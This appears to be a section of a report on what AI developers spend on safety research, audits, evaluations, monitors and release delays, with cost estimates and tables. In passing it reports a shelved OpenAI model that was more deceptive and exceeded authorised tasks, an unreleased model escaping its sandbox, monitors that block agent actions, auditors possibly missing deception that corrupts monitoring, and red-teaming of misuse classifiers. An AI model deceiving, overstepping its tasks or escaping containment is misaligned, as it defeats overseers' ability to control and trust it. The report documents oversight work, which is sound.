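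Some of his conclusions depend less on his assumptions than others. The starting probability doesn't affect which source compute should be taken from, and the length of the takeoff period hardly does. Spending relatively more on safety early remains best unless safety research becomes much more productive as models improve. But the baseline assumes the danger ends with the takeoff period. In one case where the danger continues, a plan with a constant safety share and the same 11.5 percent limit leaves a 99 percent probability of catastrophe.

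Gan writes that to test the model, researchers would need data on research compute, customer use and idle capacity, progress in capability, and how quickly particular kinds of safety work reduce the assessed danger. A developer could record the first three by keeping better accounts. The fourth is the marginal return on safety work, which can't be measured by counting papers or completed evaluations.

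## What AI developers report spending on safety and assurance

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimates that safety research used about 6 percent of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development during the week of July 13 to 20, 2026. It published the estimate on September 17 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The estimate measures resources directly, unlike a pledge or a count of published papers, but it covers only computing power at one company, which decided for itself what counted as safety research.

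Anthropic released the metrics days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". That is plausible, because a developer can log which job ran on which chip and for how long, whereas a researcher might struggle to say how much of an afternoon went to safety and how much to capability.

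### One week of compute at Anthropic

Anthropic considers the 6 percent conservative, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. The company left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, and it did not count work that improves both safety and capability as safety research. If another 10 percent of research compute went to such work, counting half of it as safety would raise the share from 6 to 11 percent.

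The figure measures only compute, so it also excludes salaries and payments to outside evaluators. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so a share of compute can't represent the whole safety effort.

In one respect, the 6 percent figure is too broad to measure assurance. Safety research includes both studying how models behave and finding ways to make them behave better, which is part of building them. People outside the company can't tell from the figure how much compute went to each.

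Press reports disagree about what another number in the release, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used for research that AI carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research compute used for such AI-driven work, whether or not the work concerns safety. Both reports put safety's share of all research compute at 6 percent, so on IT之家's reading, AI-driven work accounts for twice as large a share of compute in safety research as in Anthropic's research overall.

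A week is a short period over which to measure safety's share of research compute, because large training runs start and stop. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute in a week, with 40 going to one training run and six to safety. If the run ends and the company uses those chips to serve customers instead, safety's share rises from 6 to 10 percent, even though the safety work hasn't changed. Evaluations also tend to cluster before a release. Testing on the Navy's Growler aircraft likewise took a small share of development spending in some years and more than half in others.

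Gan quotes Anthropic's share-offering documents, which describe its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. There is therefore no separate invoice for safety compute, and the company can change the split at any time. Gan estimates that serving paying customers accounts for at most 27 to 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2026. If the rest went to research and development, 6 percent of that research and development spending would be roughly 4 percent of all compute spending.

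Anthropic also reported on a more familiar kind of assurance, checking its own AI agents. In August 2026, it analyzed more than a billion agent decisions and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reads transcripts of finished work and flags about 100,000 a week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority each week. If each review takes an hour, the reviews amount to little more than one full-time job, so most of the cost must be the compute and engineering behind the monitors. A developer could record that cost as safety research, as a safeguard or as ordinary overhead, and the share of its spending that counts as safety would depend on the choice.

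### How much the companies spend in total

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, divides the expenses of three developers into four categories. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, come from the documents for their January 2026 IPOs.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $4,100 million (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
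| Inference compute | $2,700 million (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | Included in "other" | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | $2,900 million (30%) | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
| Total | $9,700 million | $314 million | $312 million |

Inference means running a finished model, mostly for customers. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative because it worked them out from press reports. It calculated total spending by adding a projected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion, and estimated inference spending from a reported gross margin of 40 percent. Safety is not a separate category, so any safety spending must be included in the others.

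If the 6 percent from July 2026 had also applied in 2025, Anthropic's safety research would have used $246 million of compute, or 2.5 percent of the company's expenses. The cost of safety staff is unknown and could easily be larger. If safety work accounted for 5 percent of the $2.9 billion in staff and other costs, total safety spending would be $391 million, or 4 percent of expenses. At 25 percent, the total would be $971 million, or 10 percent of expenses. Knowing only the compute share therefore leaves total safety spending uncertain by a factor of two or more.

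These totals are growing so quickly that a dollar figure for safety is soon out of date. Gan reports that Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. At that rate, a developer that kept its safety compute constant would see its safety share fall from 6 to 1.5 percent in a year. Keeping the share at 6 percent would mean finding useful safety work for four times as much compute.

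OpenAI expected its compute bill to triple between 2025 and 2026, to $50 billion, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, that Epoch AI cites. It expects its data-center capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the low double digits in 2027. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's plan to sell shares, puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. Much of that money will pay for compute in later years, so dividing this year's safety spending by it would understate safety's share of spending.

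### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years.

OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its compute "to date" rather than 20 percent of its compute each year, which made the pledge much smaller than it sounded. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, or ninefold over the two years. If the pledge meant 20 percent of the chips OpenAI had in 2023, those chips would have been only about 2 percent of its capacity by 2025.

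OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute for its research. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

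OpenAI continued other safety research after the team was disbanded, so the closure doesn't show how much the company spent on safety afterward. OpenAI published no schedule for the pledge and no regular account of how much compute the team had used. Outsiders learned about the shortfall ten months after the announcement, from former employees and unnamed sources. An annual statement of chip-hours used would have revealed it just as well.

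Other targets are measured against different totals. Gan cites a 2024 article by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that calls for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A budget includes salaries, so a developer could meet that target while using much less than a third of its compute for safety. Suppose research costs are 60 percent compute and 40 percent staff. If safety work gets 6 percent of the compute, about 74 percent of staff spending would have to go to safety to reach a third of the budget.

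### Publications and headcounts

Outsiders who can't see a company's accounts often count its publications instead. They sort the titles of its papers or blog posts into safety and other research, sometimes with a language model, and calculate the share that is about safety. This takes little work and anyone can repeat it, but it measures what a company chooses to publish rather than what it spends.

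Developers have a commercial reason to keep capability research secret, because a rival could use it to build a better product. They lose less by publishing safety research, and doing so improves their reputation. Suppose a company completes 900 capability projects and publishes 90 of them, and completes 100 safety projects and publishes 80. Safety then makes up 47 percent of its publications but only 10 percent of its research. If the company publishes less of its capability research, safety's share of its publications rises even if the research itself doesn't change.

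Trends over time have the same problem, and the paper counts are often small. A research blog may publish only a few dozen posts a year, so five or ten more from one productive team can look like a change in the company's priorities. Titles also don't reliably show a paper's purpose, and a paper on making models follow instructions could reasonably go in either category. Papers differ in cost too, since one may need only a laptop and another a training run.

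Headcounts are closer to spending, because pay is a large cost and a job normally has one main purpose, but the available numbers are scattered and count different groups. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that departures had reduced the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, from about 30 to about 16. His estimate left out people who worked on the safety of existing products. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team wrote the same month that it had grown by 39 percent in the previous year and by another 37 percent so far that year. These rates don't show how large the team was or whether it grew faster than the rest of the company.

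In its October 2024 safety framework, Anthropic expected that securing its more dangerous models to its required standard would take roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. Their main job would be to prevent theft of the models, not to find out how the models behave. Only testing those defenses counts as assurance, as opposed to building and running them. The percentage is also a forecast, so it doesn't show how many people did the work.

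AI is also making headcounts less informative. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. Claude models made the estimate by researching how staff carried out tasks drawn from internal records and rating the level of automation. The exact percentage may be off, but if the trend is real, a safety team of 20 people directing many AI agents could do more work than a team of 50 without them, while spending more on compute.

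*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies track how much of their research spending goes to capital, such as chips, and how much to labor. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate. If all staff are counted as researchers, compute makes up 75 percent of the combined cost of research compute and staff at MiniMax and 72 percent at Z.ai. At Anthropic the share is at least 59 percent, because the $2.9 billion figure for staff also includes other costs. The true shares are probably higher, since some employees work in sales or administration. For companies like these, a headcount leaves out more than half of the cost of research.

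### Government testing bodies

Several governments fund institutes that test advanced AI models, and the budgets are public. The largest is the UK's AI Security Institute, which in 2025 reported funding of £66 million a year, or a little under $90 million. In the United States, Congress allowed up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 for the AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute in 2024, or about US$7 million a year.

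Together, these three budgets total roughly $105 million a year. That is less than half of the $246 million of compute that Anthropic would have used for safety research in 2025 at a 6 percent share, and about 0.2 percent of OpenAI's compute bill for 2026.

The comparison understates what the institutes can do with their money. They can test a finished model without paying to train it, often get free access from developers, and pay government rather than industry salaries. But each institute has to cover models from several companies, and part of its budget goes to research, grants and advice to ministers. The budgets are therefore an upper limit on what these governments spend on testing through the institutes. Anthropic's 6 percent is closer to a lower limit on what it spends on safety.

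Most of the institutes' costs, like those of other outside reviewers, do not appear in developers' accounts. If a government takes over some of the testing, the share of the developer's spending that goes to assurance may fall even though the model is checked more than before. The Navy's central funding of its test ranges had a similar effect on the accounts of weapon programs.

### Proposals for a standard account of compute

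A figure like Anthropic's would be more useful if every developer calculated it the same way. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a method for doing so. The method is mainly meant to let outsiders verify a slowdown in AI development, but its records would also show how much compute went to safety research.

Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, recording the type of chip, the hours used, and whether the job was research, inference for customers, inference for the company's own use, or monitoring. The company would then convert the hours to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. AI and human reviewers would classify research as "capabilities" or "non-capabilities", and the company would estimate how much of its compute had stood idle.

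Dean and Larsen give an invented example of how a developer might divide its compute. Serving customers takes 19 percent, and customer sessions that the company later uses in training take another 2 percent. Capability research takes 64 percent, non-capability research 4 percent, safeguard classifiers 4 percent and idle chips 7 percent. The same accounts can produce many different figures for the share spent on safety, depending on which categories are counted.

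| Counted as safety (invented figures) | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capability research | All compute | 4.0% |
| Non-capability research | Research compute | 5.9% |
| Non-capability research and safeguard classifiers | All compute | 8.0% |
| Non-capability research and safeguard classifiers | All compute except idle chips | 8.6% |

The highest share is more than twice the lowest, even though each job is classified the same way in every row. If companies published all the categories, readers could calculate whichever share they needed.

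Classifying the jobs is harder than adding up the hours. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic also counted work with both purposes as capability research when it calculated its 6 percent. This rule works for measuring capability research because it includes borderline work, but it makes the remaining category a low estimate of safety research. That category may also contain work that has little to do with safety, such as studies of how people use AI.

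A small error distorts the safety figure much more than the capability figure because safety is the smaller category. If safety gets 6 percent of research compute and capabilities 94 percent, misclassifying one percentage point changes the capability figure by about 1 percent and the safety figure by about 17 percent. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit the error in their method to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error could be larger than the whole category of non-capability research in their example. An account could therefore be accurate enough to verify a slowdown but not to measure safety research.

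They suggest publishing the account every two weeks, which would avoid relying on a single week. Each account would include the method, an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute in the non-capability category belonged elsewhere, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one misplaced project. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45 percent. A reader would still have to recognize the misplaced project from its description.

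These categories would not separate assurance from other safety work. Evaluations count as internal inference, along with coding agents and some of the computation for training. To measure its assurance share, a developer would have to label the logged jobs meant to find out how a model behaves. That should be fairly easy, since the engineer who starts an evaluation usually knows what it is for. When researchers find a bad tendency, train it away and measure the result in one experiment, the developer could log each stage as a separate job.

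*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends combining several kinds of measures, because no single one perfectly tracks the automation of research or its effects. Some would describe research as it happens, such as how researchers divide their time, and others would describe the company, such as how it divides spending between capital and labor. Time records would help fill the gap that compute figures leave, but they depend on people remembering what they did and classifying it the same way. Engineers on the F-22 program, for example, made its records inaccurate by charging hours spent on tests to their usual design teams.

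### Where companies disclose and who checks

A company may have reason to exaggerate its safety spending to some audiences and play it down to others. Voters and regulators may reward a high figure, while investors may see it as money that could have gone to a better product. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's share-offering documents downplay its willingness to pay real costs for safety. This is one critic's reading of long legal documents, but a company selling shares does have a motive to sound like any other business.

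Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) notes that the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. That duty doesn't specify how much to spend on safety. US accounting rules require companies to report what they spend on research and development, but not how much of that goes to safety research.

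Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, assesses its progress toward five outcomes, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety a universal practice backed by law. Reporting outcomes is sensible because spending alone doesn't make a model safe, but a budget holder needs to see both outcomes and spending to judge what the money bought.

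Dean and Larsen want companies to publish compute accounts where misreporting has consequences. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires from large developers, and later move to financial statements or a regulation with serious penalties. A chief executive who could be liable for a wrong number has a reason to pay for better internal records. An outside auditor would also verify each account.

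Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment staff. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the compute share. If they confirmed the 6 percent share over several months, the figure would no longer depend on the company's own report or on a single week in July.

An early outside assessment shows how much of the evidence may stay private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying this was to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about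 risk and a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the removed evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

An audit of the safety share should need fewer redactions. An auditor could examine the job logs in private and publish only the totals, the rules for classifying jobs and the estimated error, much as a financial auditor confirms a company's revenue without naming its customers. Even totals could reveal to rivals, for example, how much compute a company puts into training. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests giving the most sensitive measures only to governments and auditors. A share of research compute reveals less than the number of chip-hours behind it, and Anthropic has already published its share.

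## What AI evaluations, audits and safeguards cost

Developers don't publish their total spending on assurance, but many of the individual costs are known or have been estimated. Running one automated test of a model usually costs hundreds or thousands of dollars, and an outside audit or a study with human participants can cost a million or more. The computing power that safeguards use every day and the income a developer loses when it postpones a release are larger costs, and both are easy to leave out of a test budget.

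### Four levels of outside audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit for AI developers. At the higher levels, auditors see more and take less on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe the price estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
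| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Test one system with its filters on and off, read selected documents, interview key staff | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Repeat some of the company's own evaluations, attack the system at length, check that the tested model is the one in use, review release decisions | Problems in areas they didn't sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
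| 3: high | Several years | Examine any model, process or decision, and follow training runs and releases as they happen | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Verify chips and computer logs, inspect sites unannounced, use several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

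A level 1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of tests found no sign that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor could add that the company ran its own tests as described and followed its release rules. If a level 2 audit costs $700,000 more than a level 1 audit and a bad release would cost $100 million, the extra spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a bad release by at least 0.7 percentage points.

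Most of the price is probably labor. If an auditor costs $25,000 a month, $300,000 pays for 12 person-months of work and $1 million pays for 40. The estimate for the fourth and highest level looks low, because $6 million a year would pay for only 20 people, who would have to verify hardware and inspect data centers. Brundage and colleagues consider the fourth level infeasible today and the third at least very difficult. They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Several of them work for organizations that evaluate AI models, so they know the costs but would also benefit from more audits.

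### Running automated evaluations

A model answering a question set reads each question once. An agent works in steps, such as opening a file or running a command, and at each step the software usually sends the model the whole record of the task so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the fragments of text that developers charge for, the software sends the model 210,000 tokens in total over a 20-step task and 820,000 over a 40-step task. Twice as many steps therefore cost almost four times as much.

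For this reason, about 97 percent of the tokens in *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of construction-finance tasks, were input tokens. *Proof of Time* (2026) reports that raising an agent's limit from 15 messages to 30 or 50 often increased token use more than proportionally.

Discounts for repeated text reduce the cost of running evaluations. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scanned financial records, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million new input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens saved from an earlier step. Evaluators who overlook the discount can badly overstate their costs. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the cost of one run as $41.76, compared with the published $489.29.

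Many agent tests are still cheap. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 running nine models on nine benchmarks, an average of $1.84 for each of 21,730 attempts. *EarlyEval* (2026) shows that software tests can cost more, and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports higher prices for tests in which agents train models or reproduce research.

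| Evaluation | What one evaluation covers | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAgentBench | 40 finance tasks, five attempts each, at Claude Opus 4.8 prices | About $57 | *CFAgentBench* |
| TreasuryQA Bench | About 210 attempts by GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon | $130, $328 or $514 | *TreasuryQA Bench* |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | One pass through a set of software tasks | Over $2,200 for the most expensive of three models | *EarlyEval* |
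| GAIA | One agent on a set of general assistant tasks | $7.80–$2,829 | Hugging Face |
| MLE-Bench | One attempt at each of 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench | One attempt to reproduce each of 20 research papers | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |

A test can cost more without being more thorough. On the GAIA benchmark, one agent cost $2,828 to run and got 28.5 percent of the tasks right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6 percent. The software that gives a model tools and manages its steps can multiply the cost without improving the result.

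### Repeated runs and longer tasks

Testing a model once on each task gives little evidence of how reliably it behaves. Hugging Face calculates that running the nine-benchmark comparison eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. That is about 0.3 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run, but it would be a serious expense for a university or a small testing group.

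Researchers have shortened one large question set enough to cut the computing it needs by a factor of 100 to 200, and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agent tests the reduction is at most about 3.5-fold, and for tests that involve training a model there is almost none.

These shortcuts are designed to rank models, and they could easily miss a rare but dangerous behavior. A tester who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 attempts needs about 3,000 attempts. Those attempts would cost about $5,500 at the $1.84 average and about $1.4 million at PaperBench's roughly $475 per attempt.

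Tests also cost more as models take on longer tasks. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the number of tokens an agent needs in the thousands for a task that takes a person a minute, the millions for an hour-long task and the billions for a week-long task. These figures are only orders of magnitude, and they rise faster than AISI's fitted curve, in which tokens grow at most in proportion to task length.

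At the Opus 5.5 prices, a billion input tokens cost $200 if all of them qualify for the discount and $4,000 if none do. If each attempt used a billion input tokens, a test with 100 week-long tasks and six attempts at each would cost between $120,000 and $2.4 million, plus the cost of the model's output.

Stopping the agents early would save money but could make a model look safer than it is. AISI estimated the length of the cybersecurity tasks that the best models could complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The estimate was about two hours when agents could use 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours when they could use 50 million. A developer that tests with the smaller limit may underestimate what a well-funded attacker can do with the same model.

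### Human trials, red-teaming and staff

Some evaluations need human participants. In early 2025, AI models began to outperform biology experts on written tests, but those results didn't show whether the models could help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an eight-week trial with 153 novices. Some could use leading AI models and the internet, while the others could use only the internet. The researchers switched off the models' misuse classifiers and scheduled 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

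One of the organizers, writing for METR (2026), put the cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. A team of four worked on it for more than a year. The AI models helped with some steps but did not significantly increase the number of people who completed all three main tasks. Most experts had expected a larger effect, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

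The same organizer estimates that two biology question sets cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million to create. Developers can reuse a question set, so the $2.9 million set would cost $290,000 per model if it stayed useful for ten models. But models often become too capable for such tests within months. Testing several models in one trial lowers the cost per model, because most of the cost is recruiting and preparation, and adding another model is simple. Developers can also share costs. *Latest from the FMF* describes a large laboratory study funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. If five developers split a $1.9 million trial equally, each would pay $380,000.

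Red-teaming costs depend on how hard the system is to break. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that people spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's newest misuse classifiers, which comes to about $255,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. In earlier rounds, attackers found one serious weakness for every 53,000 or so queries against an old system and one for every 113,000 against its improved replacement, so each finding took about twice as much work.

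A clean result doesn't prove that a system is secure. No participant in Anthropic's paid program found a method that drew full answers to all the dangerous test questions from an intermediate version of the system. Experts outside the program later found one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Permanent staff may cost more than any one study. The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff. That is at most £660,000 (nearly $900,000) per technical employee, though the budget also covers grants and other work. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year, including overheads, a team of 20 would cost $10 million a year, about as much as ten level 2 audits at the lowest estimated price.

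### The computing power that safeguards use

Anthropic's first published misuse classifiers increased the computing needed to serve a model by about 23 percent and refused an additional 0.38 percent of customer requests. They cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on classifiers that need less computing.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced computation mostly by using less of it on easy cases. One version ran a small classifier on every exchange and sent about 10 percent of them to a second classifier, which needed three times as much computation. On average, this took 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 times the computation of running the second classifier on everything. The final system replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal signals. The probe needs very little extra computation because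 the model has already produced those signals in writing its answer.

The final system cost one-fortieth as much as an earlier design, which was itself about 50 percent more expensive than the original classifiers. If the original classifiers' overhead was 23 percent, the final system's should be about 23 × 1.5 / 40, or 0.9 percent. This agrees with the roughly 1 percent that *Exstill* attributes to Anthropic. The final system also flagged only 0.05 percent of customer traffic, which means far fewer harmless users would get a refusal.

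Anthropic spent an estimated $2.7 billion on running models in 2025. If classifiers had covered all of that use, a 23 percent overhead would have cost $621 million and a 1 percent overhead $27 million. The $594 million saved could pay for a lot of research. Google DeepMind uses a similar method for Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that its probes outperformed checks by a language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and that referring 8 percent of cases to a language model reduced errors further.

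Monitoring models for their own misbehavior can take much more compute. In August 2026, OpenAI put the compute overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20 percent (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Anthropic's 1 percent isn't directly comparable because it covers classifiers that look for misuse by customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a wider effort to secure research systems and monitor more of the reasoning that models write down as they work.

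The total depends on how much work OpenAI monitors. Its expected compute bill for 2026 was $50 billion. If $5 billion of that went to monitored work, a 20 percent overhead would add $1 billion, enough for about a thousand level 2 audits. Counting this overhead could change OpenAI's assurance share more than all its spending on audits and evaluations does.

### What a month's delay costs

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after alignment tests, Reuters reported that September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra,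 the same month.

Delaying a new model by a month costs the company the extra profit the model would have earned, not a full month's revenue, because customers can keep using the older models. The size of the loss depends on what happens to the rest of the schedule. Suppose the new model would earn an extra $80 million a month for six months, until its successor replaced it. If the successor still came out on its original date, a month's delay would cost $80 million.

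- If the successor still arrives on its original date, the new model is on sale for five months instead of six, and the company loses $80 million.
- If the successor is also a month late, the company earns the same $480 million a month later. At an interest rate of 1 percent a month, that costs $4.8 million, plus similar amounts for any later models that slip.
- If some customers move to a rival and don't come back, the company also loses the profit it would have made from them in later years.

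Even $4.8 million is more than most of the tests cost. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation of about 1,000 runs that should take a day but typically takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment fails and people have to check whether the model cheated. If a release has to wait two weeks for such a test, the delay costs $2.2 million to $37 million in this example. It would be worth spending $1 million on staff and equipment to finish a week sooner, though only barely at the lower figure.

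Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. If each month of delay costs $80 million, holding back a release for the eight weeks of laboratory work could cost about $150 million, nearly 80 times the price of the trial. The trial's organizer suggests running trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using the results to check the faster tests. This works only if the developer can tighten safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

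Pausing a training run also costs money if it leaves chips idle. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. If a pause left 100,000 chips idle, each rented at $2.50 an hour, it would cost $6 million a day. A company that can use the chips for other work loses much less, and OpenAI did move resources to safety.

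Such pauses may become more common. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Preparing the documents during the run would avoid most of the waiting.

Not all of this delay is a cost of testing. If a test reveals a serious fault, the developer would eventually have had to fix it or bear the consequences even without the test. Weapon tests, similarly, caused delay mostly by revealing technical problems. Developers would also lose fewer customers to rivals if all of them had to wait. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI said its pause had a competitive cost and called for common rules.

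### What laws and agreements require

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors, form internal safety teams and publish plans for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. Six level 1 audits would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million in total, and six level 2 audits would cost at least $6 million.

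| Law | In force | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

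The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require such audits. The New York duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. A $1 million fine is less than half a day's profit from the new model in the example above, where a month's delay costs $80 million. The fine alone would give a developer little reason to hold back a release, although an investigation could damage its reputation.

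Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have independent outsiders evaluate their models if they can find qualified ones. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that signatories comply with the EU AI Act. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, so a shortage could weaken this requirement.

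The best-known official estimate of compliance costs is the one the European Commission made in 2021, when it proposed the AI Act. For a typical "high-risk" system costing €170,000, such as software that screens job applicants, the Commission expected developers to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. These costs add up to 5 to 9 percent of the system's cost. A supporting study estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, plus about €71,000 a year.

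These estimates are a poor guide for frontier developers. Lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models after the Commission made its calculation, and a frontier model can cost thousands of times as much as a €170,000 system. We also can't simply apply the same percentage to a frontier model, because much of the work of documenting and testing a system doesn't grow in proportion to its price.

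### Who pays the auditors

If developers choose and pay their auditors, auditors have a reason to avoid findings that might lose them the next contract. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become "rubber stamping", as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They propose that level 3 auditors get their money from someone other than the company they audit, much as NASA pays for most independent software checks from a central budget.

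Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Or a regulator could collect a levy from all developers and assign the auditors itself. A levy of 0.1 percent on Anthropic's estimated expenses for 2025 would have raised $9.7 million, enough for up to nine level 2 audits. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular arrangement, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

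Separate funding would not make auditors fully independent. Without a legal right to access models and documents, they would still depend on the developer, which can refuse access next time. A contract may also let the developer cut what they publish, as Anthropic did with the October 2026 assessment by METR.

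## Applying the benchmarks to an AI developer's budget

An imaginary AI developer spends $10 billion a year on research and development (R&D), of which $7 billion pays for computing power and $3 billion for staff and everything else. It spends another $5 billion on computing power to serve customers. Depending on which published figure its finance department uses, the assurance budget could be anything from $5 million to $2.1 billion.

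| Benchmark | What it counts | Originally divided by | Share | Amount if R&D is $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, aircraft | All system testing in development | Development cost | 21% | $2,100 million |
| RAND, guided weapons | All system testing in development | Development cost | 15% | $1,500 million |
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | Safety research | AI R&D compute | 6% | $600 million |
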